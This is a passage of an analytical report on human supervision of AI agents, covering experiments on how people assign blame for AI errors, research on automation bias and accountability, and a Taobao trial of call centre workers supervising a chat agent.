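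Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they felt. Those with one action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

However, the researchers wanted everyone to experience at least one failure, so every action in the final round led to a crash, although some looked plausible. People who could choose between several useless actions still felt more responsible than people who had only one. This suggests that people feel responsible if they seem to have a choice, even when none of the options would have helped.

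The experiment can't quite establish that, because participants answered the questions after all ten rounds. In the first nine, the AI left people in the one-action group only the correct action, so they made better decisions than the other groups. The other groups crashed more drones through their own choices and may also have been thinking of those crashes when they answered. A cleaner test would ask people about a single unavoidable crash.

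An employer could exploit this effect by giving supervisors a second button, which might be enough to make them feel answerable even if neither button could stop the error. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such pseudo-choices, and argue that oversight based on them should not satisfy legal requirements. In their experiment, people with two or four available actions chose no better than people with six. Decisions improved only when one action was left, but if the AI is accurate enough to narrow the options to one, it isn't clear why a human is needed.

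People with one action felt less responsible, but participants' ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's responsibility. Its abstract describes no change, but its results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. Participants did not rate the deployer, although in a real company the deployer might well have decided how many buttons the supervisor got.

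These results count somewhat against the idea that supervisors become accountability sponges by blaming themselves, since people who plainly had no choice blamed themselves less. But their manager might still blame them. A record of the final round would show that the supervisor selected an action and the drone crashed, but it might not show that the other five buttons were greyed out. To test whether managers would assign blame differently, researchers would have to show such records to outsiders and ask them who was at fault.

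### When the employer calls the agent an employee

Some companies give their agents names and job titles. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what work. Listing agents is more common in large firms. Among managers whose firms list agents, 31% worked for companies with more than 10,000 people, compared with 17% of the other managers.

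The researchers then tested whether it matters how a document's source is labeled. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Managers in human resources got job descriptions, and those in finance got budgets. The documents were identical across three groups, but their stated source differed. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the third read that they came from Alex, a human employee.

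On average, the "AI employee" label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes compared with the "AI tool" label. Under both labels, managers found about the same number of errors, asked for a second reviewer about equally often, and held themselves about equally accountable. The analysis covered the 813 managers who returned for the experiment and passed an attention check.

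The label did seem to matter to managers whose firms already list agents on their organisation charts. They divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leadership and anyone else. With the "AI employee" label, they gave themselves about 9 fewer points and the AI about 8 more. Their error-detection score, which combines the share of errors they found with the share of their flags that were correct, fell by about 16%. The share of errors they found fell from 37% to about 30%. Their rate of requesting a further review rose from 50% to about 72%.

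In an interview for *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026), Wiles described these managers as passing the work on: "They're just kind of kicking it down the road". But they may have had a good reason to ask for help. The experiment rewarded managers for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised them if they had caught more, and most had probably caught fewer than half. By the researchers' own measure, the label made managers at these firms more accurate in deciding whether to ask for a review, relative to its effect on other managers, so they may have known that they were checking less well.

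Managers at firms that list agents were also more likely than other managers to say they review AI-generated content more thoroughly (66% against 59%). They still missed more errors when the AI was called an employee.

This result calls for caution because if researchers divide a sample in enough ways, some group will show a large effect by chance. Wiles and colleagues also divided the managers by industry, firm size and how often they used AI, and did not find the same combination of effects. The evidence is also weaker for accountability than for checking. The label's effect on accountability differed between managers at firms that list agents and other managers only at the 10% significance level, compared with 5% for error detection and 1% for requests for review.

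The shift in accountability and the drop in error detection do not always occur together. In firms with up to 1,000 employees, the "AI employee" label moved 5.5 points of accountability to the AI but had almost no effect on error detection, so it is hard to say that managers checked less because they felt less accountable. Putting agents on an organisation chart may not be the cause either. The experiment assigned only the label at random, and firms that put agents on their charts differ from other firms in many ways.

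The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group had "recently started using" the AI, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Six months of apparently acceptable work might be a reason to check someone's drafts less carefully, whatever their title. The tool group also read that they had drafted the documents themselves with the tool's help, whereas ALEX-3 had drafted them alone. An employer who starts calling an agent an employee might change all of these things together, so the experiment may be realistic, but it cannot show that the word "employee" caused the results.

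These figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper. In a July version with a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, Dunham reports the same fall of about 16% among the same managers.

Other accounts omit that the result is limited to firms that list agents. The consulting firm BCG employs three of the four people who wrote the March paper. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* reports that, in a study of more than 1,200 managers, they found 18% fewer errors when the AI was called an employee. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, also presents the 18% as a finding about people in general. The gap between 16% and 18% is minor and may come from a different measure, since the share of errors found fell by about 19% in the March version. Omitting the subgroup is more misleading. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at firms that list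 agents, the subgroup had about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each label.

Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* does mention the subgroup, and also quotes a manager whose company has an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong there, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Another manager told Wiles and colleagues that nobody would give the AI a poor performance review, but that an error was the technology's fault and not the human's. Blaming the technology would help a supervisor who could not have prevented the error, but it would be worse for the customer, because nobody can discipline an AI agent and the people who set it up may not be held responsible. Wiles and colleagues call this gap between who seems responsible and who can face consequences an accountability wedge.

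### Two different comparisons

These findings are compatible because the two experiments made different comparisons. In the bank studies, Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human partner with an AI, and the remaining human was held more responsible. In the kettle shop, this would be like replacing a colleague who might have miscounted the days with an agent that might have done so. The agent is a less convincing culprit than the colleague, so more of the blame falls on the worker. Wiles and colleagues compared an AI with an AI labelled an "employee". At firms that list agents on their organization charts, the label moved responsibility away from the human. It makes the AI seem more like a colleague, so the AI can take a larger share of the blame.

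Perceived autonomy could explain both results if a job title makes an agent seem freer to decide, but nobody has shown that it does. Researchers could test this by describing one agent with a title and one without, asking people how free each was to decide, and only then telling them about an error.

If this explanation is right, people should take the most responsibility when they work with an AI tool, less with an AI employee, and least with a human. The managers' experiment included all three, so it partly tests this. The table shows how the managers divided accountability. The shares are calculated from the estimated effects of each label, and a few points in each row went elsewhere.

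| Managers and label | Themselves | Their team | The AI system | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All managers, AI tool | 59 | 21 | 14 | 5 |
| All managers, AI employee | 58 | 19 | 17 | 5 |
| All managers, human employee | 56 | 33 | 0 | 8 |
| Firms that list agents, AI tool | 51 | 21 | 19 | 8 |
| Firms that list agents, AI employee | 42 | 24 | 27 | 5 |

The managers' own shares fall in the expected order, from 59 to 58 to 56, but the differences are far too small to distinguish from chance. That order does not hold at firms that list agents, where managers kept about 57 points with a human employee, 51 with an AI tool and 42 with an AI employee, though these estimates are imprecise.

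The managers' experiment does not reproduce the bank studies' finding, though the two results are compatible. This may be because a manager who signs off a document is accountable for it whoever wrote the draft, whereas two teammates have equal responsibility. The managers had also missed errors, while the bank employees in the stories had done nothing obviously wrong. Supervising an agent is closer to the managers' task, so the 7 to 14 points from the bank studies may overstate how much extra blame a supervisor would get for working with an AI instead of a person.

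In every row, the managers assigned more accountability to themselves than to anyone else. They gave leadership at most 8 points, although leaders usually decide whether to use an agent and how much time people have to check it. It is unclear from the managers' answers whether they thought this was fair or just expected it.

### From ratings to consequences

Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people said about responsibility and not what they would do, such as accepting a sanction or compensating a client. The difference matters to workers, who can live with a stranger's low opinion more easily than with a dismissal. Participants could move a slider without consequences, but a manager who blames a worker may have to find a replacement, deal with a union or admit to a director that the agent has a fault. Any of these could make the manager more lenient than the ratings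 suggest, while pressure from an angry client could make the manager harsher.

Discipline also tends to have thresholds. A manager who thinks a worker is 65% responsible for an error cannot partly dismiss them, so a modest change in average blame might have no effect on discipline, or quite a large one.

In the bank study about falsified information, participants rated the employee's responsibility at about 65 out of 100 on average when the employee's partner was an AI, and about 51 when the partner was human. Ratings also varied about twice as much with an AI partner. As an illustration, suppose a manager dismisses anyone they consider more than 80% responsible. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about a quarter of participants would have rated the employee with an AI partner above 80, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the employee with a human partner. The real ratings probably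 do not follow a bell curve, since the slider stops at 100 and many people may leave it near the middle. Still, a worker's job could depend more on which manager they have than on the average rating.

Ratings of blame don't translate directly into damages, which depend on legal duties and evidence. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing damages. Participants acted as jurors in a case where a patient sued a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. They sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed than if the AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI was wrong tended to help the radiologist.

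The radiologist had looked at the scan and had the authority to decide, so the verdicts were not obviously unfair. An alert that a supervisor had no time to read would leave much the same record, and jurors might judge the supervisor the same way unless someone explained the workload. The mock jurors did not sit through a trial, hear a judge's instructions or argue with one another before deciding. In most workplaces, such a case would never reach a jury, and the employer would decide privately whether to issue a warning or cut a bonus.

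An experiment could get closer to those decisions. About half of the managers in the study by Wiles and colleagues worked in human resources, where discipline is often part of the job. The researchers asked the managers who was accountable for the documents. They could also have given the managers a worker's file, varied how many seconds the worker had to catch the error, and asked whether to issue a warning.

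## Experiments on how carefully people check automated work

An employer might want to blame supervisors for errors even if some of the blame is unfair, because supervisors who expect to be blamed may check more carefully. Psychologists have tested whether accountability has this effect since the 1990s, mostly with simulated flying. Students caught more errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy, but accountability made no measurable difference to professional pilots. In recent experiments on checking AI output, paying people for accuracy has done little to improve their checking.

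### What people have to answer for

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the best-known experiment. Students used a joystick to keep a simulated aircraft on a moving target. They also watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. An automated aid prompted them, but it sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that the gauges and the map were always right.

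People make two kinds of error with an automated aid. In an omission error, they fail to respond because the aid didn't prompt them. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction from the aid even though better information contradicts it. Automation bias is the tendency to make these errors by relying on the aid instead of checking.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured this bias with the same task. Half of the 80 students had the aid. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while the others missed only 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others. They could also have prevented most of their errors, because a gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds and could be checked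 at a glance.

In the 2000 experiment, students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or accuracy afterwards made fewer errors. Having to justify their speed or how well they tracked the target did not have this effect. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) still presents accountability for performance or accuracy as reducing automation bias, whereas greater proficiency with AI does not reliably do so. This evidence suggests that holding service workers accountable only for how many chats they close will not make them check more carefully.

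Telling people to check is less effective. In another experiment in the NASA report, Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. Some also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither the requirement nor the prompt significantly reduced errors. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors.

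The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable in a flight simulator did not significantly change their performance, possibly because pilots already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but Mosier and colleagues found this only when they looked through the data afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

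Some pilots also remembered seeing warning signs that had not been there. Similarly, when a manager asks a supervisor to explain an error, the supervisor may in good faith describe a check that never took place.

Two smaller experiments provide some evidence that accountability changes how people work with automation. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students searched simulated combat scenes with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), 40 people played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, which changed how much they shared and both players' scores, but not how prepared they felt to justify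 their decisions. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long such effects last.

### When accountability improves thinking

Students and pilots may have reacted differently because accountability can affect people's thinking in more than one way. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, reviewed experiments on people who had to justify their judgements, mostly without automation. People were most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learned before forming an opinion that they would have to justify it. It also helped if they did not know their audience's views, and if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and cared about accuracy and how people reached their decisions.

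People can save effort by agreeing with their audience when they know what it wants. People who commit themselves before learning they are accountable tend to look for reasons they were right, which Lerner and Tetlock call defensive bolstering.

The flight experiment met most of the conditions for careful thinking, but a shop may meet few of them. If the manager has complained about the cost of refunds, the supervisor knows that a wrong refusal will annoy the manager less than a wrong refund. They may check the agent's refunds closely and approve its refusals with little scrutiny. By the time a customer complains about a refusal, the supervisor has already approved it and has a reason to defend it.

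There is some evidence that professionals tailor what they say to their audience. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could also lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck in an interview that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good".

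Accountability can also waste effort. Hall (2015) lists wasted resources among its documented drawbacks, citing a 1978 experiment in which helpers had too little aid to meet everyone's needs. Supervisors with more proposals than they can read face a similar problem. If they might have to defend any of the proposals, they may glance at all of them, even though checking a few properly would catch more errors.

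### Why people miss errors they could catch

People can miss an error that is in plain view for several reasons, and accountability is unlikely to help equally with each.

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has usually been right. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found that it appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched for faults. They caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. When watching the system was their only task, they did well in both conditions.

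A worker who supervises an agent while handling other chats has to divide their attention, like the participants who had to fly the plane while monitoring the automation. Holding the worker accountable for accuracy might lead them to give the agent more attention and other customers less, so an employer who wants better checking may have to accept slower replies.

Missing an error does not prove that someone was complacent. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss an objection by the engineering psychologist Neville Moray, who argued that a person watching several things should look at a reliable one only occasionally. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the reliable one fails. To show complacency, researchers must compare how often the person looked with how often they should have looked.

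Rare errors are also harder to find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. This is called the prevalence effect. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a find.

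If the same rates applied to 1,000 proposals from an AI agent, a supervisor would miss 35 errors when half of the proposals were wrong and three when 1% were. The more accurate agent is much better for customers, but its supervisor misses a larger share of the errors, and each miss may look more careless because there were so few errors to find. Reading text is different from searching a picture, so the rates may not carry over. If they roughly do, a supervisor who catches 90% of errors when they are common may catch a smaller share when only 2% of proposals are wrong.

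A better system also gives people less reason to make an effort. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 CVs with an AI's recommendations. The AI was right about 85% of the time for some recruiters and about 75% for others. Recruiters with the worse AI spent longer on the CVs, were less likely to accept its choice automatically, and made more accurate assessments.

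Accountability should help more with lack of effort than with the other two problems, because the recruiters evidently could have done better. It seems less likely to fix the prevalence effect, since people can search in good faith and still stop too soon.

### Newer experiments with AI

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest tests of what makes people correct an AI. Its 2,784 participants each checked ten suggested carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the suggestions to control the errors. The experiment varied whether participants could earn a bonus for good performance, whether they had to type in the correct figure when they rejected a suggestion, and whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong.

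The bonus had no consistent effect, although the researchers had predicted that it would improve accuracy. When people had to type their corrections, they made fewer of them and accepted more wrong suggestions. This fits Dell'Acqua's finding that people economise on effort. Saving a few seconds may influence a worker more than a bonus does, so employers who make supervisors fill in a form for every override risk discouraging them from correcting errors.

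The published version of *Bias in the Loop* confirms that the first three suggestions made no meaningful difference either. Three correct suggestions may be too few to make people complacent, since people in the older experiments watched a system for much longer.

Attitudes to AI, measured in a survey a week earlier, predicted performance best. Sceptics found more errors and were more accurate overall, so they were not simply rejecting everything. Skitka had found something similar in the flight task, where students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them. Neither result shows that making someone more sceptical would improve their work, because sceptics may differ in other ways.

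*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a bonus for accuracy did not raise people's overall accuracy at verifying facts in AI output, whether or not they had an AI assistant. The bonus may have helped people working without the assistant on the questions that the AI model got wrong, which were also harder for people. They got 67.1% of these right with a bonus and 61.4% without one, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.049). Since they did not see the assistant's wrong answers, the result suggests that the bonus made them try harder on difficult questions, but not that it made them better at resisting bad advice.

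These experiments do not refute the flight study, because they offered bonuses rather than holding people accountable. Someone who loses a small bonus doesn't have to explain to anyone why they approved a wrong figure. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by offering some reviewers of AI output a bonus and interviewing others about their decisions.

People's sense of responsibility seems to be linked to how they check an AI's work. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, and showed some of them explanations of its advice. The explanations directly reduced how often people dropped a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. But they also increased trust in the AI's competence and led people to see it as more responsible for the decision, and both were associated with accepting more wrong advice.

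The experiment randomly assigned the explanations but not the feelings of responsibility, so it cannot show that those feelings caused the errors. The same pattern appeared earlier in Skitka's flight task, where students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). The students answered after the task, so some may have said this to explain their mistakes.

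Supervising an agent is harder than any of these tasks because the supervisor has to follow a series of actions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review evidence that experienced software developers cope by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time but fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests are incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI also erodes the skills needed for oversight, as Bainbridge warned about industrial plants. Their paper is a position paper, and short experiments cannot test this claim about skills.

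### Three responses to blame

A supervisor who fears blame can check more carefully, override or escalate cases unnecessarily, or approve them and keep a record that looks good. Employers presumably want more careful checking, which is also the response best supported by evidence. Students in the flight experiment caught errors they would otherwise have missed.

The earlier example, in which 2% of an agent's proposals were wrong, shows why workers have an incentive to escalate. Suppose again that the worker values the risk of blame at $100 per missed error. Approving a proposal unread then has an expected cost of $2 to the worker. If passing it to a colleague costs nothing and removes the blame, the worker is better off passing on every proposal, even though 98% of them are correct.

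Now suppose the manager dislikes needless escalations, and each escalation loses the worker goodwill worth $10. The worker will escalate only if they think the proposal has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Doubling the penalty for a missed error to $200 lowers that threshold to 5%. With harsher blame, the worker therefore sends more cases to the colleague, including many that are probably fine.

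A second person may not catch the errors that the first one misses. When Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, the pairs made just as many errors. The second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to do, much as a colleague in a busy shop has other work.

Reviewers can also do harm by making needless changes. Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can introduce errors, and that its most demanding form requires people to leave good output alone. *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Yale with more than 500 professionals. Stronger AI models produced better work, but the advantage disappeared after human review because reviewers often edited the best output back towards the average.

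Researchers have measured unnecessary changes but have not shown that fear of blame causes them. Fuqua does not report that the Yale reviewers faced different penalties. Beck and colleagues counted how often people changed correct suggestions, but they offered a bonus and did not threaten anyone with blame. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the managers who asked for more reviews felt less accountable, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they had asked out of fear of blame.

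Approval with a paper trail is the least tested of the three. A supervisor might write "return period checked" beside every refusal without opening the order. An employer could encourage this by mistake when judging supervisors by how they decide instead of by results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments showing the benefits of that approach, but a manager who can't watch a check may end up judging the note instead.

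Commentators have inferred this response from workplace pressures. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets lead people to accept output routinely instead of scrutinizing it, especially when questioning the system seems more trouble than it is worth. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* similarly warns that requiring human review without rethinking pay and accountability can create an illusion of control. Both claims are plausible, but high approval rates alone cannot confirm them. To identify a paper trail, researchers would have to compare what people wrote with what they had opened and how long they spent on it.

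### From the laboratory to a job

Most of these experiments were short. Students in Skitka's first flight study worked for a little over an hour, and Beck and colleagues' participants reviewed only ten figures. Complacency and loss of skill may take months to develop, so short tasks probably understate them. But a worker who spends months with one agent may also learn where it goes wrong, and ten figures are too few for that.

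The participants had volunteered, often for course credit or a small payment, and none could lose a job over an error. People whose jobs were at risk might check more carefully than the participants did. They might also be more defensive, because they would have more reason to hide a mistake. The experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

Researchers also planted the errors, and did so more often than a good agent would make them. In the flight task, the aid missed or misreported 12 of 100 events. The prevalence effect suggests that people would catch a smaller share of errors if they were rarer.

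Researchers who plant an error also have to know the right answer, and in the flight task they put it on the screen. Accountability could work there because the students only had to look. It would not have helped if the gauge had been missing, and it cannot help a service worker notice a wrong date if the screen doesn't show when the kettle arrived.

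## Call centres: workers who supervise chat agents

In a trial at Taobao, Alibaba gave randomly chosen workers its AI agent to supervise and tracked their chats for 17 days. The agent saved time, but customers were less satisfied, and workers who took over after a customer had become frustrated could rarely repair the damage. Research in other countries suggests that call centre workers deal with frustrated customers more often as companies automate the easy enquiries, and that software now records every mistake the workers make.

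### How the trial worked

Wang and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats by 647 remote freelancers. In the first two weeks of August 2024, they all answered every chat themselves. On 15 August, 302 of them got the agent, and the other 345 kept answering every chat themselves until the end of the month. The researchers compared how much each group changed, so a busy sale or a public holiday should not distort the results.

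That May, Alibaba had built the agent around a large language model. It read the order and the chat history to work out the problem, asked the customer questions, and followed the same decision trees that human workers had to use. The software that alerted workers used two algorithms. One looked for language that suggested frustration or doubt about the service, and the other looked for signs that the customer wanted something the agent could not handle.

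In one chat that the paper reproduces, a customer had paid 653 for an order but was refunded only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A worker took over after three exchanges, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and sent the rest. The worker had the knowledge and authority to correct the mistake, but did so only after the customer had read the wrong answer.

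Alibaba paid workers by the chat. It multiplied this pay by a service-quality coefficient for chats that only humans could handle. For standard enquiries, which the agent could handle, it paid by volume, whether the agent or the worker resolved the problem. Wang and colleagues mention no quality multiplier for these enquiries, which suggests that a bad rating after the agent failed did not reduce the worker's pay, but they do not say this explicitly.

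Supervision was a small part of the job. Each worker supervised an average of about 38 agent chats over the 17 days, or roughly three per working day, and personally answered about 40 others. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what happens when workers supervise agents all day.

### Faster chats and lower ratings

In the group with the agent, standard enquiries took 16.8% less time, but customers rated them 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within a week about the same problem rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, they found a similar rise that was statistically significant, so the agent may have solved slightly fewer problems.

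The workers' other chats improved a little. They were 1.8% shorter, and customers rated them 0.091 points higher. Wang and colleagues think the agent let workers pay more attention to these customers. Workers switched away from each chat less often, and the time they spent away fell by about six seconds, from more than three minutes. It is still surprising that relief from three chats a day had a measurable effect on 40 others.

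Across all chats, service became 3.2% faster with no significant change in ratings. An employer that looked only at these averages would see a modest success and miss that some customers gained while others lost out.

The trial measured service, but not how stressful the workers found the job or whether anyone blamed them for the agent's failures. The agent dates from 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. A current agent would probably need help with fewer enquiries, but it isn't clear that customers would like it better.

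### When the worker takes over

Wang and colleagues also sorted the agent's chats by how they ended and compared each with a similar chat handled by a worker without the agent.

| What happened | Share of agent's chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert: the request was beyond the agent | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Alert: the customer was frustrated | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.928 |
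| The worker stepped in without an alert | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 |
| Nobody took over | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 |

The paper reports changes in length of 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and 64.6%. These are coefficients on a logarithmic scale, so the table shows them converted to ordinary percentages. Converted the same way, the overall saving of 16.8% is about 15%.

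This comparison is weaker evidence than the overall results because workers were given the agent at random, but chats did not go wrong at random. The researchers matched chats on how they began, including the type of problem, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past performance, but could not match them on what the customer did next. Everyone in the "frustrated" row became frustrated, while many of the customers they were matched with presumably stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have been unhappy with a human too, so the fall of 0.928 points probably overstates the harm done by the agent and the late takeover. Customers rated chats that nobody took over 0.858 points lower, which probably understates the agent's harm because those chats went smoothly enough to avoid an alert.

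Workers seem to have tried less hard with frustrated customers. They sent about nine messages after taking over these chats, compared with ten in other takeovers. A language model used to grade the transcripts rated workers as proactive in 44% of these chats, compared with about 57% of the others. It also rated them lower on seeking information and offering solutions, but not on empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest the cause is learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail. That is plausible, but one message fewer is a small difference, and a customer who has given up may leave the worker less to reply to.

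Pay may have contributed. If workers earned nothing for a good rating on these chats, they had little financial reason to work hard to satisfy a customer who was unlikely to forgive them. But the same pay rule applied to every takeover, so pay alone cannot explain the difference.

The timing of the takeover probably mattered more. Frustration alerts tended to come late in a chat, while workers who stepped in on their own did so much earlier, when customers were less upset. A worker giving full attention to two or three other customers could not also have watched every agent chat and stepped in sooner. Alibaba controlled how sensitive the alerts were and how many chats each worker had open, so it had more power to prevent late takeovers than the worker did.

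Earlier alerts would solve only part of the problem. Weighting each fall in ratings by its share of the agent's chats suggests that about two-thirds of the total fall came from chats that nobody took over, and less than a fifth from chats with a frustration alert. Customers whose chats nobody took over came back no more often than usual, so Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked how the agent communicated rather than what it did for them. A supervisor can fix that only by taking over the chat, which gives up the time saved, but Alibaba could change how the agent writes.

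### Specialised supervisors or mixed roles

An employer can have specialists supervise the agents' chats or, as Alibaba did, have all workers combine supervision with ordinary service work. Wang and colleagues see advantages in both. Specialists might notice an irritated customer sooner and be more willing to step in. But they would gradually lose touch with customers' problems, much as the plant operators Bainbridge described lost their skills, and they would spend their days with customers the agent had failed to help. Workers in mixed roles stay in practice and, judging by the trial, serve their other customers slightly better, but they may step in too late.

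As a rough estimate from the trial's figures, a specialist who supervised 40 agent chats a day would take over about 26 of them. In three or four, the customer would already be frustrated enough to set off an alert. A worker in the mixed role met such a customer only about once every four working days. The specialist might prevent some of these cases by watching more closely, but nobody has tested this, because every worker in the trial who had the agent had a mixed role.

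The choice also affects who can fairly be held responsible for the agent's mistakes. A specialist with a manageable number of chats would have more time to prevent errors than someone with three other customers waiting. The specialist would lose that extra time if the employer used specialisation to give each supervisor 200 chats instead of 40.

### Harder calls and angrier callers

Many call centre workers deal with customers after a chatbot has failed, without ever watching the AI work. Some of these chatbots only answer questions, so they are not agents in the sense used here. Sean O'Brady, who studies call centres at McMaster University in Canada, told Isaacs (2026), in *Angry callers, complex calls*, that companies make it harder to reach a person and AI handles the simple enquiries, so most of the calls workers take are complicated ones that make people angry. He also said that many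 workers are on medication and more are taking stress leave, but the interview gives no figures.

A small South Korean survey supports the same conclusion. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports that a trade union research institute questioned 168 call centre workers in late 2025. They reported an average of 8.55 complaints a day before AI arrived and 10.08 afterwards, an increase of 18%. Some 63% had dealt with complaints caused by AI systems, and 61% thought working conditions had worsened. The workers may misremember how many complaints they used to get, and a union survey may attract the unhappiest workers. But customers seem dissatisfied too. In the institute's separate survey of 706 people who had used AI at call centres, 54% were dissatisfied and 18% were satisfied.

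The Taobao results are consistent with this because the agent there took under a tenth of the chats, so workers still had plenty of easy ones. If an agent took half the chats, the remaining work would be harder on average, even if the agent never annoyed anyone.

Employers' targets can make this worse. Suppose half of a worker's calls take four minutes and the other half take twelve, for an average of eight. If a chatbot takes all the short calls, the average rises to twelve minutes, although the worker is no slower. A manager who still expects an average of eight minutes will think the worker is failing.

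People can lose their jobs over this. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) draws on interviews with 34 call centre workers in Britain and Greece. One, at the British telecoms company BT, described an older colleague whose cases took longer because he listened to customers before starting on the paperwork. The company eventually managed him out. The interviews took place in 2022 and early 2023, before AI agents were common, so the problem predates them.

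### Discipline by transcript

Call centres have always monitored their staff, but managers used to hear only a few calls. According to O'Brady, a union could once defend a worker over a bad call by pointing to poor training or a good record over the past year. Now a manager who wants to dismiss someone, perhaps for complaining about working conditions, can search AI-generated transcripts for every mistake that person has made, and even the best workers make some. O'Brady told Isaacs that arbitrators often don't see such evidence as targeted.

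A hypothetical worker who takes 40 calls a day for 230 days a year and makes a mistake in 1% of them will make 92 mistakes a year. A manager who can use only eight calls a month will find about one of those a year, while a manager with every transcript can find all 92. More care might have prevented any one of them, but nobody handles 9,200 calls without making mistakes.

Co-op Legal Services, a British firm, already uses AI to grade staff calls against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026). *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026) reports that workers there call the system "oppressive and dystopian". For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (2026), Pannini and Benassi surveyed workers in British telecoms and finance call centres. About 81% said their employer constantly recorded their voice, typically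 with software that analyses the emotion in a call. Workers could not see the scoring criteria, and some feared losing marks for their tone or accent. They felt less negative about the software where managers could correct its mistakes and workers could challenge their scores.

CWA, a US telecommunications workers' union, surveyed nearly 3,000 of its call centre members in 2023. Most said that AI tools sped up their work and led to more monitoring and discipline. The survey covered tools such as automated note-taking, scheduling and monitoring, so it does not isolate the effect of supervising an agent. The union also campaigns for laws on the subject, so it has an interest in the results.

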